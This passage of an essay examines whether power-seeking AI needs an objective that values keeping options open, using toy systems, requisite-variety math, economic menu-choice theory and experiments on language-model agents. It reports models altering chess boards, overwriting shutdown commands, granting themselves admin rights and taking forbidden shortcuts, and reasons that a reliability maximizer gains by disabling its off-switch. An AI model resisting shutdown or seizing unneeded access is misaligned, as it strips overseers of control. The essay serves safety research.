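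| Robot that guards a ball in a valley | Pushes to the ball and barriers in its path | Yes | Not in Flint's example |

The ball shows that convergence alone doesn't require options. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, but it can't do anything else, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits throughout. Its convergence is also easy to prevent, because the ball stops somewhere else if someone puts a barrier in its path or turns it into a cube.

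The program starts with an estimate x and repeatedly replaces it with x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2), which reduces the error (x² − 2)². From a first guess of 1, it moves to 1.004 and eventually settles at about 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and it keeps falling back towards 1.414. The program's basin has an edge, as the valley does, so Flint's claim that the program recovers from any number the computer can store isn't quite right. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, an estimate of exactly 0 never moves, and an estimate of 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then keeps moving further away.

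Of the four examples, only the tree gathers resources. It grows towards its maximum size whether it starts as a seed or a sapling, and if someone fells it, it sprouts a new trunk. It stops growing when it can't transport sugars any higher. But a full-grown tree is mostly made of material it has gathered, so it would need these resources even if nothing disturbed it. Its gathering is therefore weak evidence that robustness itself requires resources.

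The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, so Flint counts the valley with the robot as more robust than the valley without it. But the robot also adds weaknesses. One flipped bit in its memory could stop it, or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. A tree doesn't have this weakness, because every cell has a copy of its DNA. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the tree or the robot is more robust without specifying the disturbance.

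Experiments on robustness face the same problem. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies Lenia, a simulated world where patterns on a grid change by a fixed rule and some sustain themselves. The experimenters applied one kind of disturbance, an occlusion, at many points of each pattern and counted how often the pattern recovered. They note that this reveals only a slice of the basin of attraction. These patterns recover without choosing among alternatives, because each state of the grid has exactly one successor.

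### Where the corrections come from

Convergence narrows the range of states a system can later occupy. If the ball is equally likely to start at any of 100 places in the valley, the entropy of its position is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, at the start and 0 bits once it comes to rest.

Disturbances widen the range of possible futures again, and the system needs different corrections for different disturbances to narrow it. A ball pushed to either side has to move back the other way, and the slope moves it back in both cases. In the program, a single formula gives a different correction for each wrong estimate. When the slope isn't enough, the robot has to make its own corrections, such as lifting the ball over a barrier.

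Resisting disturbances requires a variety of responses, but an agent needn't keep them open as options. They can be part of the landscape or follow from a fixed rule. Where an agent does have to supply them, we can calculate how many it needs.

### Counting the responses

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called the relevant result the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, states it as

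V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses and V(E) the variety of the outcomes that remain. Variety here is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so eight possibilities have a variety of 3 bits. K is the variety that the surroundings absorb without a response from the regulator.

For example, suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and should stay at 0. A gust of wind moves it to one of the eight positions, all equally likely. The regulator sees where the dial is and may turn it back once. Nothing else absorbs the gusts, so K = 0.

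If the regulator can turn the dial back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps, it can restore the dial to 0 from positions 0 to 3. From positions 4 to 7, it can't reach 0, but it can always bring the dial to 4. That leaves two outcomes, the minimum under the law, since 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If the regulator can turn the dial back by anything from 0 to 7 steps, it has eight responses and can always restore the dial to 0. Being able to turn it back by 8 to 15 steps as well would give the regulator sixteen responses, but wouldn't reduce the number of outcomes, which is already one.

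The calculation assumes that the regulator knows which disturbance occurred before it responds. It also assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the regulator responds to them in the same way, so no single response can correct two of them. Even then, the law gives only a minimum. A regulator with eight responses that all turn the dial by an even number of steps could return it to 0 from the even positions but only to 1 from the odd ones.

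Under these assumptions, a regulator never needs more responses than there are disturbances, so eight disturbances require at most eight responses. An option-keeping objective has no such limit. If the dial had sixteen positions, an empowerment maximizer would score highest when it could reach all of them, even if the wind only ever moved the dial to eight.

### Fewer responses than disturbances

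The regulator often needs fewer responses. Suppose a spring pulls the dial from each odd position to the even position below it. Only four positions then need correcting, so K is 1 bit and four responses are enough. Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell absorbs blows without any response, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each blow. The tortoise can be as robust as the fencer with far fewer options.

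A regulator can also use the same few actions repeatedly. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease how much it moves at random, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. The dial's regulator would need only two actions, "turn back one step" and "wait", if it could act seven times between gusts. Its empowerment would be 1 bit over one action but 3 bits over seven, because it could turn the dial back 0 to 7 steps. The law still holds if sequences of actions count as responses. However, a regulator with only two actions needs more time, so it would fail if the gusts came too quickly.

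Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that treating it as a general truth may cause designers to overlook effective controllers. He is right that the law follows from its assumptions about which responses correct which disturbances, and Ashby accepted that it did not depend on experiment. The law is therefore a poor argument that robust systems in general need many options, but the calculation still holds when its assumptions are met.

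Another way to need fewer responses is to intervene once and then let go. *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics* (2013) describes a method for steering a network, such as a food web, towards a desired state by using a forecast to find one or a few pushes that bring it into that state's basin of attraction. The network then settles by itself, without further monitoring or correction. Pushing it further inside the basin also protects it better against noise. *Networkcontrology* (2015) mentions the alternative of moving the basin so that it contains the network's current state. With the ball, the first method is like carrying it into a valley, and the second is like digging a valley around it. Both require some options beforehand, but giving them up afterwards doesn't make the ball any less likely to reach the bottom.

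### One more safeguard

So far, the disturbances have come from a fixed list. Heylighen and Joslyn argue that a system might face an unlimited variety of disturbances, and conclude that we should always try to maximize its internal variety to prepare it for anything. This comes close to recommending an option-keeping objective for the sake of robustness.

Their conclusion doesn't follow from the law alone. A system may never meet most possible disturbances. Extra responses help only if they correct something the existing ones don't, and they also have drawbacks. But a system that maximizes the probability of reaching its target has a more direct reason to expand.

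Suppose that the robot can install safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, independently of the others. The ball reaches the bottom if at least one of them works. With n safeguards, the probability of success is

1 − 0.1ⁿ,

which is 0.9 with one safeguard, 0.99 with two and 0.999 with three. Each new safeguard removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, but the risk never reaches zero. If safeguards cost the robot nothing that it values, it will always gain by adding another. Since safeguards need materials and energy, it will also have a reason to gather these without limit. Bostrom's agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips has the same problem, because its goal is modest but its demand for certainty isn't.

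A robot that stops as soon as it reaches a probability of 0.99 would install two safeguards. The stopping matters, because a robot that merely regards every probability above 0.99 as equally good has no reason to install a third safeguard, but no reason to avoid installing a thousand either. A small penalty for each safeguard would give that robot a reason to stop at two.

Even a maximizer may stop adding safeguards if installing them is risky. Suppose each installation has a 0.1% chance of wrecking the valley. The probability of success is then 0.999ⁿ × (1 − 0.1ⁿ), which is 0.9880 with two safeguards, 0.9960 with three and 0.9959 with four. The robot should therefore install three, because a fourth would remove only 0.09 percentage points of risk and add about 0.1.

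Safeguards also often share a weakness, which can make a maximizer expand in a different way. Suppose again that installation is safe, but that all the safeguards use the same power cable, which fails one time in a hundred. With three safeguards, the probability of success is 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. A thousand more safeguards on the same cable would raise it by at most 0.001, whereas making the cable perfectly reliable would raise it by almost 0.01. The robot should therefore turn from the valley to the cable, then perhaps to the power station. At each stage, the most useful thing to control is whatever now causes the most failures, and this may be far from the ball.

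How long the target has to last also matters. Flint points out that every optimizing system in a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power, and suggests either assuming an outside supply or requiring convergence only up to some time T. If the robot uses one unit of energy a day, guarding the ball for a year takes 365 units, but no finite supply is enough to guard it forever.

This is a good argument that a reliability maximizer could seek resources and control, but it would do so because of the instruction to maximize. A system can be highly reliable without doing anything to become more reliable. The ball is very likely to reach the bottom of a steep valley, though it never makes the valley steeper, and the square-root program converges without trying to protect the computer it runs on.

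### Is reliability an option-keeping objective?

Reliability depends on a single outcome, not on the number of possible futures, so maximizing it and keeping options open can require opposite actions. Maximizing reliability is therefore not an option-keeping objective, and the robot does not support the claim that power-seekers need one.

Suppose a robot has to keep a vault door shut. It can weld the door, which keeps it shut with probability 0.999, or stay on guard with a key, which gives 0.99. A robot that maximizes reliability welds the door, even though it can then never open the door again. If the robot can affect nothing but the door, an empowerment maximizer keeps the key, because with the key it can bring about two outcomes, open or shut, instead of one. The most reliable choice may even be to remove the robot's options altogether, for example if someone could steal the key.

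A defender of the claim could point out that the reliability maximizer often does keep options open, in the form of different ways to reach its target. A robot with three safeguards has three such ways, and it needs two of them only in case the others fail. Like Ben, it keeps options as a means, which supports the middle version of the claim but not the strong one. The defender's point doesn't apply to the welded door, where the robot made its target more certain by leaving itself no choices.

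A system may also have a very wide basin and no options while it runs. For example, *Optimizing the stable behavior of parameter-dependent dynamical systems* (2011) proposes a method for making a target's basin as large as possible in systems whose settings someone can choose at the start but can't change once the system is running.

Robust convergence concerns how many starting points a system can reach its target from, whereas keeping options open concerns how many end points it can reach from a given start. Suppose a river system has ten landing places, one of them on a lake, and an unpowered boat drifts to the lake from all ten. The lake's basin, meaning the set of places from which the boat can reach it, contains ten places, but the boat has only one possible destination from each. If the boat is given an engine strong enough to take it from any landing place to any other, the basin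 still contains ten places, but the boat has ten possible destinations from each.

In this example, there are 10 pairs of a starting place and a destination the boat can reach from it when it has no engine, and 100 when it has one. Adding up the basin sizes of all destinations gives the same total as adding up the number of destinations available from each starting place, because both count the same pairs. So widening one target's basin needn't increase the average number of options, but widening many targets' basins without narrowing any others must increase it.

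This links options to retargetability more closely than to robustness. In Flint's examples, no tiny change can give the ball a new target, but changing a few of a robot's memory cells can make it put a vase somewhere else. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all of its cells at once. If a robot can put a vase in any of ten places equally reliably, it must already have the arms, wheels and energy to reach all ten. It still has them when its current goal involves only one of those places.

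So designers who want a general-purpose machine will build one with many options, whether or not its objective rewards options. Such a machine has power but doesn't necessarily seek it, since it may have no tendency to acquire more. Flint suggests that being able to change a system's target while keeping the system robust may point towards something like the concept of an agent. If so, agents tend to have options because their targets can be changed, not because they value options.

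Some systems divide cleanly into a robot and the things it acts on, a property Flint calls duality. Convergence in such a system may depend on keeping the robot working, which would give a reliability maximizer a reason to protect it. The ball and valley contain no separate machine to protect.

### Robustness against the off-switch

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a more worrying conclusion in a comment on Flint's essay. He treats a task as an environment and a target set, and says a machine solves the task if adding the machine to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. In his view, a machine's intelligence is more general if it can solve more varied tasks, and solve them faster and more robustly. Shah expects people to apply increasingly general AI systems to increasingly valuable tasks. These systems would also withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly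 including attempts to turn them off. He thinks this would tend to be bad if their targets weren't the ones people wanted.

Robustness against one kind of disturbance doesn't guarantee robustness against another. Flint's robot can get the ball over barriers, but a single flipped bit can stop it working. Similarly, a system that could cope with thousands of kinds of barrier might still have an off-switch that always worked. To resist shutdown, the system would need a way to prevent or reverse it, and its designers might not have given it one.

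But a response designed for accidents may also work against deliberate intervention. Suppose a delivery machine restarts automatically after a power cut because its owners don't want it to stand idle. If someone pulls the plug to stop it and later restores the power for another reason, it will start delivering again, because the restart mechanism responds the same way to deliberate and accidental power loss. The machine doesn't need to value its survival or options, or to understand what the person wanted.

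A reliability maximizer has a stronger reason to resist being switched off. Suppose the power cable is now perfectly reliable, but people switch the robot off one time in a hundred before the ball reaches the bottom. With three safeguards, its probability of success is again about 0.989. Disabling the switch would raise this by almost 0.01, about ten times the most that further safeguards against barriers could add. As the robot gets better at handling other causes of failure, the off-switch causes a larger share of the failures that remain.

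Shah's comment therefore describes two ways robustness could lead a system to stay on. A fixed mechanism could keep it running without any reasoning about means, as Carl's habit keeps his tank full. Or the system could work out that shutdown threatens its target, which is the familiar instrumental reason. Neither requires an objective that rewards options for their own sake. The first may also be a counterexample to the middle version of the claim, if staying on counts as power-seeking even when no one chose it for that purpose.

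The danger in Shah's argument also depends on the system having an unwanted target. Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. That view is compatible with his comment, which gives a reason to expect robust systems but much less reason to expect any particular target.

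### Unknown worlds

Vanessa Kosoy, the reviewer who objected that Flint's definition leaves out learning in unknown worlds, regards agency as optimization plus learning. She argues that bacteria optimize for infection and runaway global warming optimizes for higher temperatures, so if we ignore learning, we have to put AI in the same category as pandemics and global warming, even though these risks need very different solutions.

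Kosoy is right that Flint's definition doesn't single out AI, but it can still be a good definition of optimization. *Defining optimization*, an explanatory page by researchers seeking a formal definition, counts simple attractors as boring optimizers and agents as more interesting ones. Flint's definition can also accommodate learning, at least formally, if one treats the unknown features of the world as part of the system's starting configuration. An agent that reaches its target in a thousand different worlds then has a basin that includes all thousand.

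This step in the argument doesn't distinguish learning from other ways of coping with the unknown. A ball rolls to the bottom of many valleys, and a thermostat can heat both a small house and a large one, but neither has to find out which valley or house it is in. A fixed response is enough if it works in every environment the system might face. If different environments require incompatible actions, the system has to find out which one it is in before committing to an action.

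Suppose a machine has eight levers and could be in any of eight equally likely worlds. In each world a different lever brings about the target, and pulling a wrong one locks the machine forever. If it chooses without learning anything, it succeeds one time in eight. But suppose it can read three signs, each of which rules out half of the remaining worlds. It must keep all eight levers usable until it has read the first sign, four until the second, two until the third, and only one after that.

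The unknown world, like the gust of wind that moves the dial, can require a different response in each of eight cases, and the number of cases limits how many options are useful. But the machine has to discover which case it is in, so it needs time and information as well as levers. Once it has read the last sign, a machine that aims only at its target could let seven of the levers become unusable, whereas an empowerment maximizer would try to keep all eight usable, provided that their effects differed.

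Learning therefore gives an agent a reason to keep options open that doesn't apply to the ball or the square-root program. This reason is strongest when a wrong choice is irreversible, a problem that Kosoy's review mentions but sets aside. It weakens as the agent learns, unless the agent expects to keep meeting new kinds of worlds. An agent that expects this can't list in advance what it will need, so it has reason to hold on to things useful in many worlds, such as energy, time and the ability to undo its mistakes.

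Kosoy goes further and says that agency is hard to avoid in any AI system powerful enough to make a decisive difference to the world, even if nobody designs it to be an agent. She also objects that Flint gives no example of an optimizing AI system that isn't an agent. The square-root program is close to being one, although few people would call it AI. But it does only one small task in a world that never changes, so it doesn't show whether a system could handle many difficult tasks in unfamiliar worlds without learning, and hence without sometimes having to keep its options open.

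## How could one tell that an option-keeping objective is present implicitly?

Preserving options is not enough to show that something has an implicit option-keeping objective. A wedge that holds a fire door open preserves options for everyone in the building, but it has no objective. If preserving options were enough, the claim that power-seeking requires an option-keeping objective would be true by definition and would not help designers detect one.

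On a workable definition, a system has an implicit option-keeping objective if it favours states with more possible futures even when the extra futures are useless for its task, and if it would choose a different state if that one had more. This makes the objective more than a description of what the system happens to do. Anna has such an objective even if she has never put her taste for a full tank into words. Ben doesn't, because he loses interest in the tank once he reaches his sister's. Carl doesn't either, because he would fill up on Friday even if floods had closed every road out of town.

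But all three fill their tanks, so watching them at the petrol station isn't enough. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s as choices between menus.

### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

Someone who books a restaurant chooses a menu now and a meal later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices of this kind. He assumed that a person ranks menus consistently and never considers a menu worse than a shorter one it contains. He also assumed that if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. With a finite number of dishes, anyone whose ranking meets these conditions acts as if the value of a menu A were

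V(A) = Σ max U(z, s),

where the sum runs over the person's possible future tastes s, the maximum is over the dishes z on the menu, and U(z, s) is the value of dish z to someone with taste s. In other words, she acts as if she will discover her taste at the table and then order the best dish for it. Someone with a single, known taste would be just as happy with a menu that had only her favourite dish. Someone with several possible tastes may prefer a menu with steak and salad to a menu with either alone.

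Suppose that one ticket allows a visit to a lake tomorrow, while another allows a visit to either the lake or a museum. Anna counts destinations, so she values the tickets at 1 and 2. Dora doesn't care about options, but she will want to visit exactly one of the two places tomorrow and doesn't yet know which. A visit to that place is worth 1 to her, and a visit to the other is worth 0. Kreps's formula gives 1 + 0 = 1 for the lake ticket and 1 + 1 = 2 for the other. With any number of places, Dora's sum equals the number of places on the ticket. She and Anna therefore rank all tickets the same way, so we can't tell from their choices between tickets which of them likes options for their own sake.

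The same is true of artificial agents. In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks positions in the same order as Anna's count. An observer who saw only which positions an empowerment maximizer preferred could describe it as an agent that has an ordinary goal but hasn't discovered it yet.

Kreps's formula closely resembles POWER, with tastes in place of reward functions and a sum in place of an average. But Turner and colleagues choose a distribution of reward functions before they calculate POWER, whereas Kreps infers the tastes from a person's choices, and more than one set of tastes can fit the same choices.

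*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) reduced this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries, much like the positions that Tarsney compares. The set of possible future tastes is then essentially unique. The paper also allows for people who sometimes prefer commitment, such as a dieter who would rather not see cake on the menu. However, the tastes still describe only how the person acts. Their probabilities also remain undetermined, because a taste that is twice as likely but half as strong contributes the same amount to a menu's value.

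### Watching the second choice

Anna and Dora behave differently when they use the ticket. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine choices between menus with later choices from them. One of their axioms requires that if adding an item makes a menu strictly better, the person must have some chance of choosing that item. They interpret this to mean that options are valuable only as a means. If both places are equally likely to appeal to Dora, she will go to the museum on about half of her trips, so she satisfies the axiom. Anna violates it if she always goes to the lake but keeps paying extra to have the museum as an option.

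A violation can also result from a mistake. Ahn and Sarver suggest that someone who wants both steak and salad on the menu, but always orders steak, may have wrongly expected to want salad. Repeating the choice helps to separate the explanations. A driver who made a mistake should stop paying for the museum once she notices that she never goes there, while Anna will keep paying. But it takes many trips to establish that a driver never goes. Even if she has skipped the museum on 100 trips, the chance that she will want it on the next one could plausibly be as high as 3%, and she might reasonably pay a little for that.

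Another check is whether new information changes a person's choices. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, lets choices between menus depend on outside information, because existing theories couldn't separate people's tastes from their beliefs about those tastes. If Dora and Anna each learn today that they will want the lake tomorrow, Dora will stop paying for the museum, but Anna will keep paying.

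### How such an objective could arise unstated

Natural selection might produce a preference like Anna's. Under Salge and colleagues' behavioural empowerment hypothesis, evolved organisms without a specific goal act as if they were maximizing their empowerment. In their example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how a corkscrew affects their chances of survival. Selection gives too little feedback to prepare an organism for every possible situation, so a general preference for being prepared could serve as a proxy for reproductive success, as pain does for physical harm.

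Salge and colleagues don't propose a stronger version of the hypothesis, that organisms compute their empowerment. They acknowledge that research hasn't yet settled the weaker version, and that its general form may not be suitable for experiments. To test a related hypothesis, that evolution increases organisms' empowerment, they suggest evolving simulated agents for some other objective and measuring whether their empowerment rises. A rise would show that evolution builds bodies with more options, but not that the agents prefer having those options.

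In artificial agents, the most direct source of such an objective is an entropy bonus. The four-legged robot that learned to walk with no other reward is good evidence that the bonus alone can be enough. Alongside an ordinary reward, the bonus may have little influence, so finding it in the training code doesn't show that the trained agent keeps options open for their own sake. Designers can check by training a second agent without the bonus and comparing the two.

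Training on many tasks could have a similar effect without any bonus. Suppose trainers put a robot in a warehouse and announce its destination only after it has been moving for ten seconds. The best policy is to head for a place that is convenient for many destinations, so training rewards the robot for ranking places much as POWER does. If the trainers later announce the destination at the start and the robot still goes to such a place first, it is keeping its options open when it no longer has a reason to. The agent in Thorstad's example, which collected keys and ignored the chests they opened, is evidence that an agent can also keep pursuing a resource without using it for its original purpose.

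*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that if changing the setting of an agent's goals can easily redirect its choices, most settings lead it to favour actions that keep options open, even when the agent isn't optimal. The paper applies this result to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. But like the theorems about optimal policies, this one compares many settings, so it doesn't show that an agent produced by one setting values options.

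Finally, an agent may earn reward for every step until an episode ends. If each step gives a reward of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, going on forever is worth 2, so the agent will turn down a reward of 1 for stopping. The agent values duration, though its behavior can look like option-keeping. It would accept a safe cell with only one available action. The four-legged robots rewarded for survival often stayed in one place, which supports this distinction.

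### Tests that could come out either way

A useful test must allow for the possibility that no option-keeping objective is present. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel to room 4 and loses a point for every minute it takes. It already has the key to room 4, and it knows that its work ends with this delivery. A one-minute detour would let it collect the keys to sixteen other rooms. The test is whether the robot gives up a point to gain options that are useless for its task.

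A robot whose only objective is the delivery won't make the detour. With all the keys it could open 17 rooms instead of one, a gain of log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. If it values each bit at 0.3 points, the keys are worth 1.2 points and it will fetch them, but at 0.2 points per bit they are worth 0.8 and it won't. Skipping the detour shows only that the robot values options at less than about 0.24 points per bit, and skipping a shorter one would give a tighter limit. If the robot loses no points by taking the keys, taking them reveals little, since a robot with no preference might also pick them up.

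The experimenter also has to make sure that the options are useless and that the robot knows this. Otherwise, a robot that maximizes reliability might seek the key to room 5 as a safeguard for the delivery, because the lock on room 4 could jam and the rooms might have a connecting door.

An agent that never commits may also have an option-keeping objective, like the empowerment maximizer that waits at the hub forever. But an agent might wait because it expects to learn something, so the experimenter should tell it everything relevant before offering the final choice.

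The third question is whether option-keeping changes with the circumstances. If the robot collects keys because its destination is uncertain, it should stop when someone tells it the destination. If it collects them for tomorrow's deliveries, it should stop on its last day. The experimenter could test for habit by replacing the locks with badge readers, so that the keys no longer open anything.

| Situation | Robot that values options for their own sake | Robot that keeps options as a means | Robot with a habit of collecting keys |
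|---|---|---|---|
| The keys cost time and its task can't use them | Collects them if the price is low enough | Leaves them | Collects them |
| Finishing the task would end all other options | Holds back if it values the options more than the task | Finishes the task | Finishes, unless the habit gets in the way |
| It learns its destination in advance | Still wants all the keys | Takes only the key it needs | Collects them all |
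| Badges replace keys | Wants a badge that opens many doors | Takes a badge if its task requires one | Still collects keys |

Real agents may combine these motives, so a single result will rarely be conclusive. The tests are more informative together, especially if the same agent takes them under different conditions, with changes in how much it must give up to keep options open and how much information it has.

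### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, took an early theoretical step towards applying such questions to trained agents. They consider all the goals compatible with an agent's training, meaning those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that had learned to reach the coin would have behaved the same as one that had learned to reach the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

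Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to states it has never visited. It can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If shutting down is best under some goal, swapping the rewards for shutdown and a repeatable state gives another goal under which avoiding shutdown is better, as in the switch example. Since neither state appeared in training, both goals fit the training equally well. If there are n such repeatable states, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine.

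This argument works only if the agent doesn't discount future rewards too heavily. If it needs ten steps to reach a charging point where it can then stay, its visits there have a total discounted weight of 3.9 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.004 at γ = 0.5, and the argument requires a weight above 1. It also requires that no reward be negative. Suppose that shutting down gives a reward of −1 once and staying on gives −2 per step. If these two rewards are exchanged, shutting down gives −2 once and staying on gives −1 per step, which adds up to −10 at γ = 0.9, so the agent still shuts down.

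Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that each goal compatible with its training is equally likely to be the one it learns. Thorstad's doubts about counting relabellings apply here too, since training might favour some compatible goals far more than others. Even if it doesn't, the proof isn't evidence of an implicit option-keeping objective, because the agent in it has an ordinary goal and avoids shutdown to collect its reward. It would commit to the charging point if it valued that, and it wouldn't give up reward to keep alternatives it didn't intend to use.

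### Measuring a language model's influence

Researchers can also measure how many options an agent gains as it works. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for agents that act through text, such as language models that browse the web. Counting states doesn't work well for these agents, because two differently worded descriptions of the same web page look like different states. The method therefore converts the text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. Neural networks then estimate how much an agent's action helps predict what it will observe later.

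The result, called effective empowerment, depends on how the agent actually acts. The woman who always leaves her light switch up would score zero, even though she could flip it, because the measure includes only influence that the agent exercises. It does not show why the agent acts as it does.

In three of the four kinds of web task that Song and colleagues studied, models with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. The measure could mislead when an agent's influence had nothing to do with its task. In about 40% of its runs on a copy of the website Reddit, one model went to outside sites, including the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment but didn't help it complete its tasks. In simulated customer service for a shop, smaller models made up many invalid commands. The wide variety of error messages that resulted made these models appear to have more influence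 than a larger model.

Song and colleagues also removed an agent's automatic login to a shop's administration page. The agent, based on GPT-4o, had to find a username and password and type them in, which it managed in 137 of 182 runs. On average, estimated empowerment was 0.27 bits when it typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure must be an estimation error, but the estimate was higher for valid credentials, as expected. The method can therefore help detect when an agent gains access, without anyone listing those moments in advance.

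However, the agent needed the login to do its tasks, so an agent with no interest in options would have logged in too. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent seeks power. To test for an option-keeping objective, they would have to give the agent tasks that didn't need the login, penalize logging in, and see whether it still logged in.

### Access that the task doesn't need

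Many experiments on language models measure something other than the options a model keeps. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes cases that researchers have treated as signs of power-seeking. Some models changed the position on a chess board when they faced a much stronger opponent, especially after learning that they couldn't win by normal play. Others, partway through a series of maths problems, overwrote a command that would have shut them down. But changing the board serves a single outcome, winning, and a model might block shutdown just to finish the problems. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that later analysis suggests ambiguous instructions explain much of the shutdown result.

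*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested more directly whether models take more access than a task requires. The researchers put seven leading language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ten maintenance tasks in a row. For instance, a model might have to create a user account that can only read log files. Also giving itself unrestricted administrator rights would count as power-seeking. A language model judged the behaviour, and the researchers used human labels to correct for its errors.

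Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected estimates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. The judge detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly prompted models to do it, so it didn't overlook obvious cases. Getting extra access usually took only a command or two, so even a fairly weak preference for keeping options open should have shown up often. The low rates are evidence against a strong preference of this kind in these models. A weaker one might still exist, because the models were supposed to use no more access than necessary and may have followed that rule despite preferring more.

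The positive cases are harder to interpret. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks where seeking power offered some advantage, and the models could see the names of the tasks still to come. A model that gave itself administrator rights during the third task might have done so to help it complete the seventh. This would exceed its authority, but it would be keeping options open as a means to completing a task.

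*Instrumental Choices* varies the circumstances more systematically. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and could either request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

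The models took one of the shortcuts in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Blocking the official procedure, so that the model could succeed only by taking a forbidden shortcut, had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the standard version, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

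One would expect this pattern from agents that take resources or avoid shutdown because their task requires it. An agent that wanted credits for their own sake would have had much the same reason to take them when the official procedure worked. But several of the shortcuts have little to do with keeping options open, such as submitting a job from someone else's account. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also stress that their labels record what a model did and don't identify the cause.

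Their design includes a comparison closer to the test with the unused keys. In two versions the model is allowed to take the shortcut, but the shortcut helps with the task in only one of them. A model that took it equally often in both would seem to have some objective besides the task, or a habit. But a permitted shortcut has little downside, so a model that is indifferent between taking it and leaving it might still take it. Giving the useless shortcut a downside would make the comparison a much better test for an option-keeping objective.

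A different approach is to compare a model with earlier versions of itself. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3, which are copies saved during training. Comparing them can help show whether a behaviour appears during a particular stage of training. But the study defines the behaviour for its AI judge as pursuing unrequested intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, in service of an assigned goal. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model values resources only as a means or has come to value them for their own sake.

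Evidence from outside such tests has the same limitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to learn how an evaluation would score them. This suggests they wanted access as a means, but it can't establish their objectives, because an agent that also valued access for its own sake could have given the same reason. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.
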